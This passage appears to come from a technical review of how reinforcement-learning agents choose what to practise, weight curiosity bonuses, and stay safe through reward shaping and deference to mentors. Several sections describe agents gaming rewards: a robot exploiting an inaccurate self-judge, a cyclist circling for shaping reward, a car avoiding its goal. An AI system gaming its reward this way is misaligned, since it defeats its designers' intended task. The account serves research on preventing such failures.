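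The agent had three simulated teachers. One was good at throwing and the other two were good at placing. The agent misread the sign of two accelerations in each demonstration by the second placing teacher, so mimicking that teacher's movements gave the wrong result. Emulation still worked because the agent could see where the ball ended up. The agent could mimic or emulate each teacher, or explore alone, which gave it seven strategies.

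Each run lasted 8,000 movements. After every 1,000, Nguyen and Oudeyer tested the agent on outcomes spread evenly over everything it was meant to learn. Its average error across the two skills was lower than that of agents that only explored, only mimicked or only emulated. It seldom mimicked the teacher it misread or asked the throwing teacher for help with placing. Over time, it worked more on placing and explored alone steadily more often, as in the worked example.

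These choices are strong evidence that the agent could identify which teacher was useful for what. The lower error is weaker evidence for choosing by progress. None of the rival agents mixed the seven strategies at random, so some of the benefit could have come from the mixing alone. For throwing, even random movements worked well. The simulation was also deterministic, so a change in the result always reflected a change in the movement. A real arm taking 48 seconds per movement would need more than four days to make 8,000 movements.

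Duminy and colleagues tried a successor to SGIM-ACTS, which predates its 2018 paper, on a physical robot, the upper body of a small humanoid called Poppy. The robot held a stylus and learned to touch points on a tablet and draw lines between them. Each movement used six joints and was described by 37 numbers, and repeating a movement did not always touch the same point. The teacher's demonstrations showed only how to touch a point, and came from another Poppy with slightly different joint alignment.

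The robot that chose between exploring and imitating did better from the start than one that only explored, and it later overtook one that only imitated. The robot that only explored had concentrated on a smaller part of the tablet, while the one that only imitated had mostly reached points close to the demonstrated ones. The experiment shows that the method can cope with some physical noise and a slightly misaligned teacher, but again it included no comparison with a random mixture.

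### Comparing with task reward alone

The arm in SGIM-ACTS had many outcomes to master and no single task. If someone wants the middle drawer open, progress is a less reliable guide, because an arm can make rapid progress at rattling the top drawer. Chen and colleagues used a task-based measure: whether an agent earns more task reward with a curiosity bonus than without one.

To find out, their method, EIPO, trains one policy on task reward plus the bonus and another on task reward alone. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, from the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the same idea to a teacher. In place of a curiosity bonus, the agent gets a penalty for acting differently from the teacher. In a common notation, the first policy in both methods learns from:

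R = R(task) + [ w / (1 + λ) ] · R(extra)

R(extra) is the curiosity bonus or the imitation penalty, w is the most weight it can have, and λ is zero or more. The methods then adjust λ by:

new λ = old λ − μ · [ J(with extra) − J(task only) ]

J is the total task reward a policy earns, excluding the bonus or penalty, and μ controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose μ is 0.1 and w and λ are both 1, so the extra reward has a weight of 0.5. If the policy with the extra reward earns 12 and the other earns 10, λ falls to 0.8 and the weight rises to 0.56. If the policy with the extra reward earns 8 instead, λ rises to 1.2 and the weight falls to 0.45.

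With this method, the designers choose a starting point and an upper limit for the weights in the report's weighted sum, and the agent's results determine how the weights change from there. The method also measures benefit more directly than learning progress does, because it compares learning with the extra reward to learning without it.

#### Curiosity bonuses in Atari games

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small maze. The task reward was at the top, but the bottom corridor contained dots that moved to new places in every episode and so kept producing a curiosity bonus. An agent with a fixed bonus weight often stayed in the corridor. EIPO raised the weight until the agent had found the task reward, and later lowered it.

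On the 61 Atari games, an agent trained with EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring one trained on task reward alone, compared with 0.49 for ordinary Random Network Distillation. EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring an agent whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. The weight of EIPO's bonus fell during training in most games but rose in some. In Carnival, one of the games where it rose, the score jumped near the end as the weight increased, an improvement that a steadily shrinking bonus might have prevented.

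EIPO helped mostly by avoiding harm in games where the bonus was a distraction. In games where curiosity already helped, it did about as well as the best version of Random Network Distillation. Its gains were less consistent when it used the bonus from Pathak and colleagues' Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Chen and colleagues suggest that the settings for λ may depend on the kind of bonus, in which case designers would still need to do some tuning.

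#### A teacher that sees too much

Shenfeld and colleagues use a maze called Tiger Door to show how imitating a teacher can fail. A reward and a trap sit at the ends of two branches, and they may swap places between episodes. The teacher can see which is which, but the student can't unless it first makes a detour to press a button. The teacher never presses the button, so a student that copies it perfectly learns to guess at the fork and succeeds half the time.

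A harder test used a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a target orientation by touch. The teacher knew the pen's position and speed and succeeded 78% of the time. A student that copied this teacher succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 47% for one that learned from task reward alone and 73% for one trained with TGRL. The student had to slide its fingers along the pen to feel how it lay, which the teacher had no reason to do. In TGRL, the weight on imitating the teacher started high and fell during training, and none of the fixed weights that Shenfeld and colleagues tried did as well.

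TGRL can also help with a poor teacher. In Tiger Door, a teacher that succeeded only 40% of the time produced a student that always succeeded. In another maze, Lava Crossing, a teacher with the same success rate produced a student that succeeded 65% of the time, while an agent with no teacher never succeeded.

#### What the comparison needs

The comparison is useful only if the policy trained on task reward alone learns something. If neither policy ever opens the drawer, both earn 0 and λ does not change. The agent then gets no guidance about the teacher or the bonus at the stage when it most needs help. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce this problem by letting both policies learn from all the rollouts, so that one lucky success helps both. They acknowledge that the policy without a teacher may still fail to learn, which would make the comparison ineffective.

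Shenfeld and colleagues also point out that an agent may have to get worse before it gets better. A student that abandons the teacher's route may perform badly until it learns what the button does, and by then the rule may have pushed it back towards the teacher. This problem resembles the late progress in the physics example, and they suggest that overcoming it may require an exploration bonus.

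The comparison takes practice time too. In TGRL, half the rollouts come from the policy without a teacher. In simulation this takes only computing time, but on a robot half the attempts would use a policy that may be clumsier and more likely to break something.

### When to explore

These methods set how much weight exploration gets over the course of training, but an agent also has to decide at which moments to explore. An arm that reliably reaches the handle but often loses its grip should make its usual reach and try something new only once it gets there.

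In *When should agents explore?* (2021), Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues studied when to explore in seven Atari games. Many agents explore for one step at a time, which Pîslar and colleagues compare to learning to ride a bicycle by turning a pedal once every few minutes. Their agents had separate modes for exploring and pursuing the score, and could switch between them several times during a game. In explore mode, an agent either acted at random or followed the bonus from Random Network Distillation.

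Some agents switched at regular or random times. Others used a signal that measured how far things had departed from expectations. Without discounting, it is:

D = | V(then) − [ reward since then + V(now) ] |

V is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose V is 0.8 as the arm reaches for the handle. A few steps later the handle has slipped, the arm has received no reward, and V is down to 0.3. D is then 0.5, which could be large enough to trigger exploring. Because D is an absolute value, an unexpected success could also trigger it.

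Rewards differ greatly in size between games, so no fixed threshold for D would suit them all. Pîslar and colleagues adjusted the threshold automatically to produce a target rate of switching. In some versions, a bandit algorithm chose that rate and the length of each exploring period, favouring settings that led to high scores.

Agents that could switch modes during a game did better overall than those that explored one step at a time or for whole games. The signal used to time the switches helped less consistently. In one comparison with switching that ignored the signal, it clearly helped only in Frostbite. Starting by exploring helped in some games but consistently lowered the score in others. With only seven games and three runs per version of the agent, these results support adapting the timing to the task more than using any particular signal.

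Adapting everything at once can be counterproductive. Pîslar and colleagues found that using two bandit algorithms together was sometimes harmful, because each one's experiments made the results noisier for the other. They recommend giving the algorithm at most a handful of settings to choose from. An agent that has to choose its task, strategy, teacher and timing from the same few hundred attempts would have this problem more severely.

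Results from Frostbite also give some indication of the risks for a robot. A random action in that game can easily kill the player, and agents that switched at random times did better than those that switched at regular intervals. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that random timing may have produced some games that, by chance, had little random movement. A robot near a shelf of glasses would need a more reliable way to avoid harmful random actions.

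### What a real robot practises next

The most recent test of choosing by measured benefit used a physical robot arm. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, published in September, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) built FIND, a system that chooses which task a robot practises next. They first trained a vision-language-action model on demonstrations of eight tasks. The tasks formed four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug and taking it down, so that one attempt could set up the next.

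FIND repeats the following cycle:

1. A vision-language model looks at the table and identifies which of the eight tasks are possible. If the drawer is already open, opening it is not.
2. A program gives each possible task a weight that depends on p, the robot's success rate over its last 20 attempts at that task.
3. The program picks a task at random in proportion to these weights, and the robot attempts it.
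4. The vision-language model compares images from before and after the attempt and records a success or a failure.
5. This result is the reward for learning, and it also updates p.

The weight is:

weight = max(ε, 1 − p)

The small number ε makes the robot occasionally practise even a task it has mastered, which helps reveal any decline. Suppose the robot can open the drawer 90% of the time, put a cube in a bowl 60% of the time and hang a mug 50% of the time. If these are the only possible tasks, their weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the robot chooses them 10%, 40% and 50% of the time.

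FIND therefore favours tasks that the robot does badly, not those where it is improving fastest. If the robot could never learn to hang the mug, p for that task would stay at 0 and the robot would choose it two-thirds of the time, much as a curious agent might keep watching a noisy television. Fang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the demonstrations have already given the robot some skill at every task.

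In return, the measure is easier to estimate, because a success rate over 20 attempts is half as noisy as the difference between the first ten and the last ten. In a representative six-hour session, the robot made 456 attempts, an average of 57 per task. That is too few to measure modest progress accurately.

FIND also compares copying with learned behaviour from one movement to the next. As in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a small network corrects the movements of a frozen model, but in FIND the robot uses a correction only if a critic predicts that it will bring enough benefit. This resembles the comparison in TGRL, but FIND uses predictions for single actions and does not need a second policy to practise separately.

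Over five training runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. People judged 20 test attempts per task in each run, and the results did not feed back into training. The success rate improved substantially less when Fang and colleagues removed either the weighting of tasks or the check on corrections. This is direct evidence that choosing what to practise can help a real robot, though from only one set of tasks.

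The robot also needed little supervision. People had to rearrange the scene 30 times in the six-hour session, usually because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. Its longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. But people had chosen the tasks, made sure they came in reversible pairs, and recorded 50 demonstrations of each.

### Who supplies the measure

In SGIM-ACTS, the agent chooses how to improve, using a measure of improvement that its designers define. The method assumes that they can describe every outcome in numbers and define the distance between any two outcomes. This is easy for a thrown ball, because the agent can compare where it landed with the target. For a drawer, the designers might use the difference between the desired and actual opening. The robot would need some way to measure the opening, and scratching the cabinet would not lower its measured competence.

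Later work kept this dependence but let the agent decide more. In *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, Nguyen (2024) has the agent use one measure of progress in competence to choose the task, the tutor and the strategy, and to decide whether to break a task into smaller ones. Using a single measure makes these choices comparable, but an error in that measure can affect all of them.

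A robot in someone's home would often have no distance measure supplied by its designers, so it would have to judge its own success. Random errors in that judgement are manageable. If seven strategies all produce no progress and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best-looking strategy will show progress of about 0.07 on average. More attempts with each strategy would bring that figure closer to zero.

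More attempts would not correct a judge that always makes the same mistake. Suppose a robot in a system like FIND opens the drawer in 40% of its attempts, and the judge also accepts half of the failures. The measured success rate is then 70%, so the weight for the drawer is 0.3 when it should be 0.6. The robot learns from false successes and practises the task less than it should.

The task-reward comparison can go wrong in a similar way if self-reward replaces task reward. Suppose a policy guided by a teacher earns an average score of 60 for opening the middle drawer. A policy without a teacher earns 90 by opening the upper drawer, which the judge mistakes for the middle one. Under TGRL's rule, the 30-point difference would raise λ and reduce the teacher's weight, so the agent would rely less on demonstrations when it had found a way to hack the reward.

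In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the judge seems to have been accurate. Its verdicts matched people's on all 100 pairs of images used to test it. During the final stage of training, it put the robot's success rate at 70.4%, close to the 71.9% from separate tests judged by people. But both rates are averages over eight tasks, so errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Checking each task separately would be more informative. With 20 human-judged attempts, the standard deviation of the estimated success rate is at most about 11 percentage points. This sample would usually reveal the 30-point error in the drawer example, but a 10-point error could easily go unnoticed.

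## The view that bonuses may guide learning but not change its goal

An agent that adjusts the weights of its own bonuses can still end up pursuing a bonus in ways that hurt its task performance. EIPO, for example, lowers the weight of a curiosity bonus when the bonus seems to reduce task reward. But Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that this kind of tuning gives no general guarantee that the final policy is the best one for the task. Researchers who want that guarantee argue that self-generated reward is safe only if every policy that maximises the total reward also maximises the task reward. An agent may earn bonuses for novelty or progress while it learns, as long as they cannot make a policy that is worse at the task earn the highest total reward.

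### How a small bonus can outweigh the task

Suppose a robot arm receives a task reward of 1 for opening the middle drawer, which ends the rollout, and a bonus of 0.1 for every step on which it rattles the top drawer. With γ at 0.99, rattling forever is worth:

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

Opening the middle drawer straight away is worth only 1. Each step the arm spends rattling before opening it loses 0.01 of the task reward but earns 0.1, so the policy with the highest total reward never opens the drawer.

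Any bonus below 0.01 a step would make opening the drawer the best policy again. But that limit falls to 0.001 if γ is 0.999, and a bonus that small may be too weak to guide an arm that has never opened the drawer. A bonus that fades is less of a problem. If it were 0.1/√n, where n is the number of rattles so far, it would drop to 0.01 after 100 rattles and the arm would have no further reason to wait. Bonuses that do not fade, such as the prediction error from a noisy television, remain a danger.

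Hand-written bonuses have failed in the same way. Forbes and colleagues recount how a simulated cyclist, rewarded for moving towards a goal, rode in small circles without ever reaching it. The cyclist earned reward whenever it moved closer and was not penalised for moving away. A football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

### A bonus that cancels out

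In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The cyclist would earn this bonus for approaching the goal and pay it back for moving away. To see that the same holds for any behaviour, add up the discounted bonuses over a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

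total = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the next one subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way, so after T steps only two terms are left:

total = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the rollout continues. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the arm started. The same argument applies from any later state, so the bonus changes the value of every action there by the same amount:

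Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the most task reward the arm can expect after taking action a in state s. Subtracting the same number from every action's value cannot change which action is best.

The table shows this for an arm that can rattle a drawer. The potential is 1 while the arm is pulling the handle and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.99. The arm starts with its hand off the handle.

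| Behaviour | Bonus at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Never touches the handle | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Pulls and holds on | 0.99, −0.01, −0.01, −0.01, … | 0 |
| Pulls and lets go repeatedly | 0.99, −1, 0.99, −1, … | 0 |

Single steps can still earn a large bonus, but no way of behaving earns more in total than any other.

The proof needs more care when a rollout ends after a fixed time, because γᵀΦ(s_T) may be too large to ignore. Suppose a rollout lasts 100 steps, and a badly chosen potential is 5 at the top drawer's handle and 0 everywhere else. An arm that finishes at that handle keeps a bonus of 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 5, or about 1.8, which is more than it could earn by opening the middle drawer. In 2017 Marek Grześ proposed setting the potential to zero at the last step, which removes this term.

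A bonus that always adds up to the same total can still help, because the arm receives parts of it long before they cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains Eric Wiewiora's 2003 result that, for simple learners that keep a table of action values, the bonus affects learning in the same way as initially filling the table with Φ(s) instead of zeros. The potential is thus a first guess about which states are valuable, and experience can correct a bad guess.

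Ng and colleagues suggested using each state's true value, if known, as its potential. The reward and bonus at each step then add up to 0 on average for the best action and to less for any worse action, so the arm only has to look one step ahead. In practice, a designer who knew the true values would hardly need reinforcement learning, but a rough estimate can still be useful.

### Why curiosity does not fit the theorem

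The original theorem assumes that a state's potential never changes. A curiosity bonus depends on everything the agent has experienced, so it can change even when the arm and the cabinet are in the same state as before.

In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the proof to potentials that change over time. The bonus then uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it reaches, so the terms still cancel. But designers do not usually write curiosity bonuses as a difference between potentials, so an ordinary one is not safe until someone converts it to that form.

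#### Repaying the bonus

Forbes and colleagues' conversion is called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation, or PBIM. It uses the fact that any stream of rewards is already a difference between its own future totals. If F is the bonus at step t and U is the discounted sum of all bonuses from that step onwards, then:

F(t) = U(t) − γU(t + 1)

This is the potential-based form with Φ = −U, so the agent can receive its normal bonus at every step but the last without knowing U in advance. Only the end of the rollout needs a correction. There, PBIM subtracts everything the agent has earned in bonuses, with interest to undo the discounting:

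last bonus = −[ F(0)/γᴺ⁻¹ + F(1)/γᴺ⁻² + … + F(N − 2)/γ ]

N is the number of steps in the rollout. With γ at 0.99, an arm that received a bonus of 0.1 on each of the first 99 steps would have to receive a penalty of about 17 on the hundredth. When the bonuses and the penalty are all discounted back to the start, they cancel exactly.

The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Random Network Distillation meet this condition, but most versions of empowerment do not. Forbes and colleagues also warn that the large penalty at the end may temporarily teach an agent that states late in a rollout are bad, which is unhelpful if it most needs to explore those states. A normalised version of PBIM reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus at each step, so that the final penalty is close to zero on average.

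Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) lets designers choose when a penalty cancels each bonus. In the version that Forbes and colleagues recommend, the agent receives the penalty D steps after the bonus or at the end of the rollout, whichever comes first. With D at 1, the arm receives a penalty of 0.101 on the step after a bonus of 0.1. If D is as long as the rollout, GRM is the same as PBIM, and if D is 0, the bonus disappears. In two small simulated worlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, both methods kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes made it learn faster.

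#### Fading or correcting the bonus

In 2022 Paniz Behboudian and colleagues proposed PIES, which multiplies the bonus by a number that falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. After that the agent learns from task reward alone, so the bonus doesn't change its final goal. But the agent has to find its final policy without the bonus, and someone has to decide in advance how long the agent will need it.

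The most flexible of these methods is ADOPS, which Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, introduced. The agent keeps separate estimates of the task reward and the bonuses still to come. In slightly rearranged form, the rule for correcting a bonus F is:

if Q_task < V_task, lower F until Q_task + F + γV_bonus(s′) is just below V_task + V_bonus

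if Q_task ≥ V_task, raise F until Q_task + F + γV_bonus(s′) is at least V_task + V_bonus

Q_task is the task reward the agent expects after a particular action. V_task and V_bonus are the task reward and the bonuses it expects from its current policy. If the condition already holds, F stays the same.

The table gives an invented example in which V_task is 0.5 and V_bonus is 2, so the dividing line is 2.5.

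| Action | Q_task | Bonus F | γV_bonus(s′) | Total | Corrected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rattle the top drawer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | just under 0.2 |
| Pull the middle drawer gently | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Pull the middle drawer firmly | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

The correction stops the arm from preferring to rattle the top drawer. A firm pull leads to more task reward than a gentle one, but the gentle pull still has a higher total. This changes as the policy changes. Once the arm always pulls gently, V_task is 0.6, and the correction makes a firm pull at least as attractive. Once it always pulls firmly, V_task is 0.7, and a gentle pull becomes strictly less attractive. Training should therefore settle on the firm pull.

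The proof assumes that training does settle in this way and that the estimates are accurate. But ADOPS allows bonuses that the other methods would spoil. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a bonus equal to the task reward. This bonus is harmless because it only doubles the reward, but a potential-based conversion would remove its information about which actions are good.

### A test in Montezuma's Revenge

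Forbes and colleagues compared all four methods in Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which Burda and colleagues had tested the Random Network Distillation novelty bonus. Every agent received this bonus, either unmodified or after one of the conversions. They ran each version of PBIM once, each version of GRM ten times, and each of the other methods 20 times.

PBIM never scored a point. A game could last 4,500 steps, and with γ at 0.99, a bonus from the start of such a game grows by a factor of about 10¹⁹ before PBIM subtracts it at the end. These penalties made the agent stand still almost every time. In the environments where PBIM had sped up learning, rollouts had lasted at most 640 steps, for which the factor is about 600.

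A short delay avoids such penalties, and GRM did best with D at 1. But it scored significantly lower than the plain novelty bonus, with p-values of 0.009 for the normalised version and 0.031 for the other. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good.) One likely reason is that a repayment on the next step cancels most of a steady bonus, leaving the agent little reason to keep exploring.

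PIES started well, but its scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and they never recovered. It scored lower than the plain bonus, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). The agent apparently still needed the bonus to find its way through the game.

All three versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than the plain bonus, but only ADOPES was significantly better. ADOPES phases the correction in gradually because the agent's estimates are poor at first. Its p-value was 0.038, which is fairly weak evidence given that three versions were compared. The advantage of ADOPS over PIES is much clearer, since all three p-values were below 0.0001.

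Too high a weight may also have put the plain bonus at a disadvantage. PIES did well while it was lowering the weight, and a version of ADOPES that started with half the usual weight learned faster than the others. Forbes and colleagues did not test the plain bonus at a lower weight, so it is unclear how much of ADOPES's advantage would remain.

The results also show that a guarantee about the best policy may matter little to an agent that is far from finding it. PBIM, GRM and PIES are all proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but all three made the agent worse at a task where it needed the bonus to find any reward.

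### What information is worth

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, have a different objection to the way PBIM cancels bonuses at the end of a rollout. What an agent learns in one rollout is still useful in the next, so they see little sense in cancelling its whole value. They propose a theory of what bonuses should reward, and use it to design bonuses that don't need to be cancelled. Russell also co-authored the 1999 theorem.

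Their theory uses a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the state describes the arm and the cabinet. Here it also includes the agent's history h, which is everything it has observed so far. The agent starts with beliefs about what kinds of world it might be in and how likely each is. A learning algorithm is then a policy that chooses actions based on this larger state, and the best one earns the most reward on average, counting the reward it gives up while exploring as a loss.

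Lidayan and colleagues split the value of such a state into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

The history h₀ contains only the agent's starting situation, so V(s, h₀) is the value of state s to an agent that has learned nothing. They call this the value of opportunity. The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much the agent's experience changes the reward it can expect from s.

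#### The caterpillar and the bush

A caterpillar hatches on a weed that provides a reward of 21 each time it eats. There is a bush nearby, and getting there costs 5. In 10% of worlds the bush provides 150 each time, and in the rest it provides nothing. With γ at 0.95, staying on the weed is worth:

21 / (1 − 0.95) = 420

If the caterpillar goes to the bush and finds food, it can stay there for a total of 150/0.05, or 3,000. If it finds nothing, it can return to the weed, which leaves it with about 374 counted from its first bite at the bush. Going to look is therefore worth:

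−5 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374) ≈ 600

The caterpillar should look in the bush, but many common learning algorithms choose actions as though later information will never change their plans. Such an algorithm compares staying on the weed, worth 420, with moving to the bush and staying there whatever it finds, worth only 280. Because it leaves out the option of coming back, it never explores. A bonus for gathering information can make up for this mistake.

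The same numbers illustrate the split. The value of opportunity at the weed is 600. A caterpillar that has returned from an empty bush can expect only 420, so its information is worth −180. A caterpillar that learned the bush was full without making the trip could expect 2,845, so its information would be worth 2,245. Bad news has a negative value by this definition, but the average over both cases is about 62, so information that takes no trip to get is worth having.

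#### When a bonus misleads

Bonuses for prediction error, rare states or varied actions point the agent towards valuable information. Rewards for getting closer to a goal, and penalties for bending a joint too far, correct its guesses about opportunity. On this theory, a bonus misleads the agent when the bonus does not match the actual value. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that gets a penalty for surprises. The penalty is sensible near erratic drivers, but the changing adverts in Times Square are also surprising, so the taxi might take needless detours around a safe and popular destination.

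The theory can explain why a bonus fails, but using it to choose a bonus in advance is harder. A designer would have to know how likely the different worlds are, and calculating the true value of information is usually impractical outside small examples such as the caterpillar's.

### Bonuses that reward what the agent has learned

Lidayan and colleagues define a potential for the agent's whole history:

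bonus = γΦ(h after the step) − Φ(h before the step)

The potential could be the number of different states the agent has visited, or the accuracy of its predictions. They prove that bonuses of this form are safe when a program is searching for a good learning algorithm, and that no other form is safe in every such problem. Their proof again relies on the potentials cancelling.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this result in a game with two levers. One lever paid out with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and an agent had ten pulls to find the better lever and use it. A training program improved the agent's strategy over many such games. Early strategies switched levers too often, so they encouraged commitment with a potential equal to the number of pulls on the first lever to pay out. With this potential, the program found good strategies sooner and still arrived at the best one.

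When the program received that number directly as a reward, it settled on sticking with the first lever that produced a win. If the agent chooses levers at random until it wins, the first win comes from the bad lever in about one game in ten. An agent that sticks with that lever then loses an average of 0.8 on each remaining pull.

#### Potentials that can only rise

An ordinary robot is trying to learn one good policy, not to find a learning algorithm, and its history continues from one rollout to the next. For this case, Lidayan and colleagues require a potential that has an upper limit and never falls. The proof has three steps:

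1. Over a rollout of N steps, the bonuses add up to γᴺΦ(h at the end) − Φ(h at the start). Only the potential at the end depends on the policy.
2. A potential that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually level off. After some point in training, it can rise by no more than a tiny amount ε.
3. From then on, the bonus can make one policy look better than another by less than ε. The policy with the highest total therefore earns within ε of the most task reward possible.

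For a cabinet with three drawers, the potential could be the number of handles the arm has tried. Once the arm has tried all three, the potential stays at 3, and with γ at 0.99 the bonus is −0.03 on every step, whatever the arm does. This penalty could give the arm a reason to end a rollout early, so when a rollout does end early, Lidayan and colleagues add all the remaining bonuses at its last step.

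They tested a similar potential, equal to the number of different levers tried, on a learner with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The learner explored more than it did without a bonus and ended up pulling the right lever every time. When it got a bonus for varied pulls, it kept switching between the right lever and others.

#### Mountain Car

Lidayan and colleagues' larger test was Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to reach a flag on a hill. It must first climb the opposite slope to build up momentum. The task reward is −1 per step, and a rollout lasts up to 200 steps or until the car reaches the flag. They compared three bonuses, with ten training runs for each:

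- A direct reward for distance from the bottom of the valley helped the car climb higher early on, but it then learned to avoid the flag. The reward was four times the distance, so anywhere more than 0.25 from the bottom it outweighed the −1 for each step. Reaching the flag would have ended this income.
- The same distance as an ordinary potential did not lead the car astray, but did not help it either. This may be because the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled back down, which it had to do to gain momentum.
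- A potential based on the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training never fell when the car rolled back. With this bonus the car learned to reach the flag sooner than without one, and it did not start avoiding it.

The test supports the theory and shows that an ordinary potential can be safe without being useful. But Lidayan and colleagues already understood what the car had to do, and they would have found it harder to choose a measure for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

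#### Converting curiosity

Prediction error can fall, so it cannot be used as a potential that can only rise. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting curiosity into two bonuses. One uses an ordinary potential based on how unfamiliar each state is to a model that stays fixed during the rollout. The other uses a potential based on the best accuracy the agent's prediction model has achieved so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching random images cannot keep raising that accuracy, so a noisy television would soon stop producing a bonus.

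They tested this in a row of eight positions with a task reward at the far end and a source of random changes near the start. With a large enough weight, ordinary curiosity reliably trapped the agent at the random changes. With the converted version, the agent found the task reward faster than an agent with no bonus and kept collecting it. The experiment used a hand-made measure of unfamiliarity and a tiny world, so it is more a check of the idea than evidence that the method works with a robot's camera images.

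### Limits of the guarantee

All these proofs show that a bonus preserves the best policy for the task reward, which may not match the intended goal. Suppose an arm is meant to open the middle drawer, but the sensor that delivers the task reward cannot distinguish it from the upper one. If the upper drawer is easier to open, the best policy for the task reward is to open that one. A safe bonus would leave this policy in place and might help the arm find it sooner.

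The guarantee is also useless without a task reward. A potential-based bonus gives every policy the same total, so a robot that received nothing else would have no reason to prefer opening the drawer to waving its arm. Schroeder and colleagues' robots learned from a model's score alone, so they could not have received that score purely as a potential-based bonus.

A more promising approach would combine a model's progress score with a reliable signal of success. If the score were used only as a potential, its errors could slow learning but could not change which policy was best. The steps-to-go reward in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments includes such a term, but the rest of the reward also comes from the model's estimates, so the model's errors can still change which policy is best.

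The proofs do not guarantee faster learning either, and they cover less of modern practice than they seem to. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential should make no difference, but Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 experiment by Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko in which doing so measurably changed how well the bonus worked with neural networks.

Stored experience causes another problem when the potential changes during training. If an engineer updates one potential in an old record but not the other, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the potential-based form, but the reward then changes slightly after every update. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorems do not cover how well the learner learns from a changing reward.

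On a physical robot, the most serious limit may be that the proofs cover the best policy but not the robot's behaviour while it is learning that policy. In the rattling example, the arm gets a bonus of 0.99 for pulling the handle and loses it only when it lets go or over many later steps. An arm that has not yet learned about this later loss may pull much too hard and break the drawer, even though the bonus does not change which policy is best.

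## The view that an unsure agent should defer to a mentor

A robot can break things while it is still learning, so some researchers argue that an agent should not act on curiosity or self-assessment alone when a mistake could be permanent. When the agent does not know what an action will do, they want it to let a trusted mentor decide.

The argument starts from a limit on trial and error. As Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an agent that learns only by trying actions cannot tell an excellent untried action from a disastrous one. Curiosity gives it a reason to try both. Self-assessment comes after the attempt, which is too late for a broken drawer. A mentor can supply the missing information before anyone takes the risk. (SGIM-ACTS also asks teachers, but to learn faster, and DAgger asks about mistakes the learner has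 already made.)

### Why an agent that tries everything gets trapped

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent can meet a well-known standard for learning only by exploring so much that it eventually ruins itself. The standard is asymptotic optimality:

V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, in every computable environment

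hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t. V is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that point with its own policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V* is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. An environment is computable if a program could simulate it. The condition above is the strong form of the standard, and a weak form requires only that the average gap between V* and V shrink to zero.

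The standard is lenient about past mistakes. A robot that has destroyed its own arm counts as optimal, because no policy could do better without an arm. But the standard demands a great deal of exploration, because the agent has to succeed in every computable environment. Suppose a drawer keeps jamming, and an arm pulls it hard five times without success and never does so again. Cohen and colleagues' argument then runs as follows:

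1. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth hard pull, and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards.
2. The arm never makes a sixth hard pull, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both worlds.
3. In the second world, it passes up the maximum reward every time the drawer jams, so the gap between V* and V never closes.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent has to close that gap, so it must make a sixth hard pull. The same argument then applies to the seventh, and to every one after that.

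The argument applies to any computable course of action in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. It assumes the agent cannot already expect near-maximum reward forever in the real world, because otherwise the imagined world would offer nothing better.

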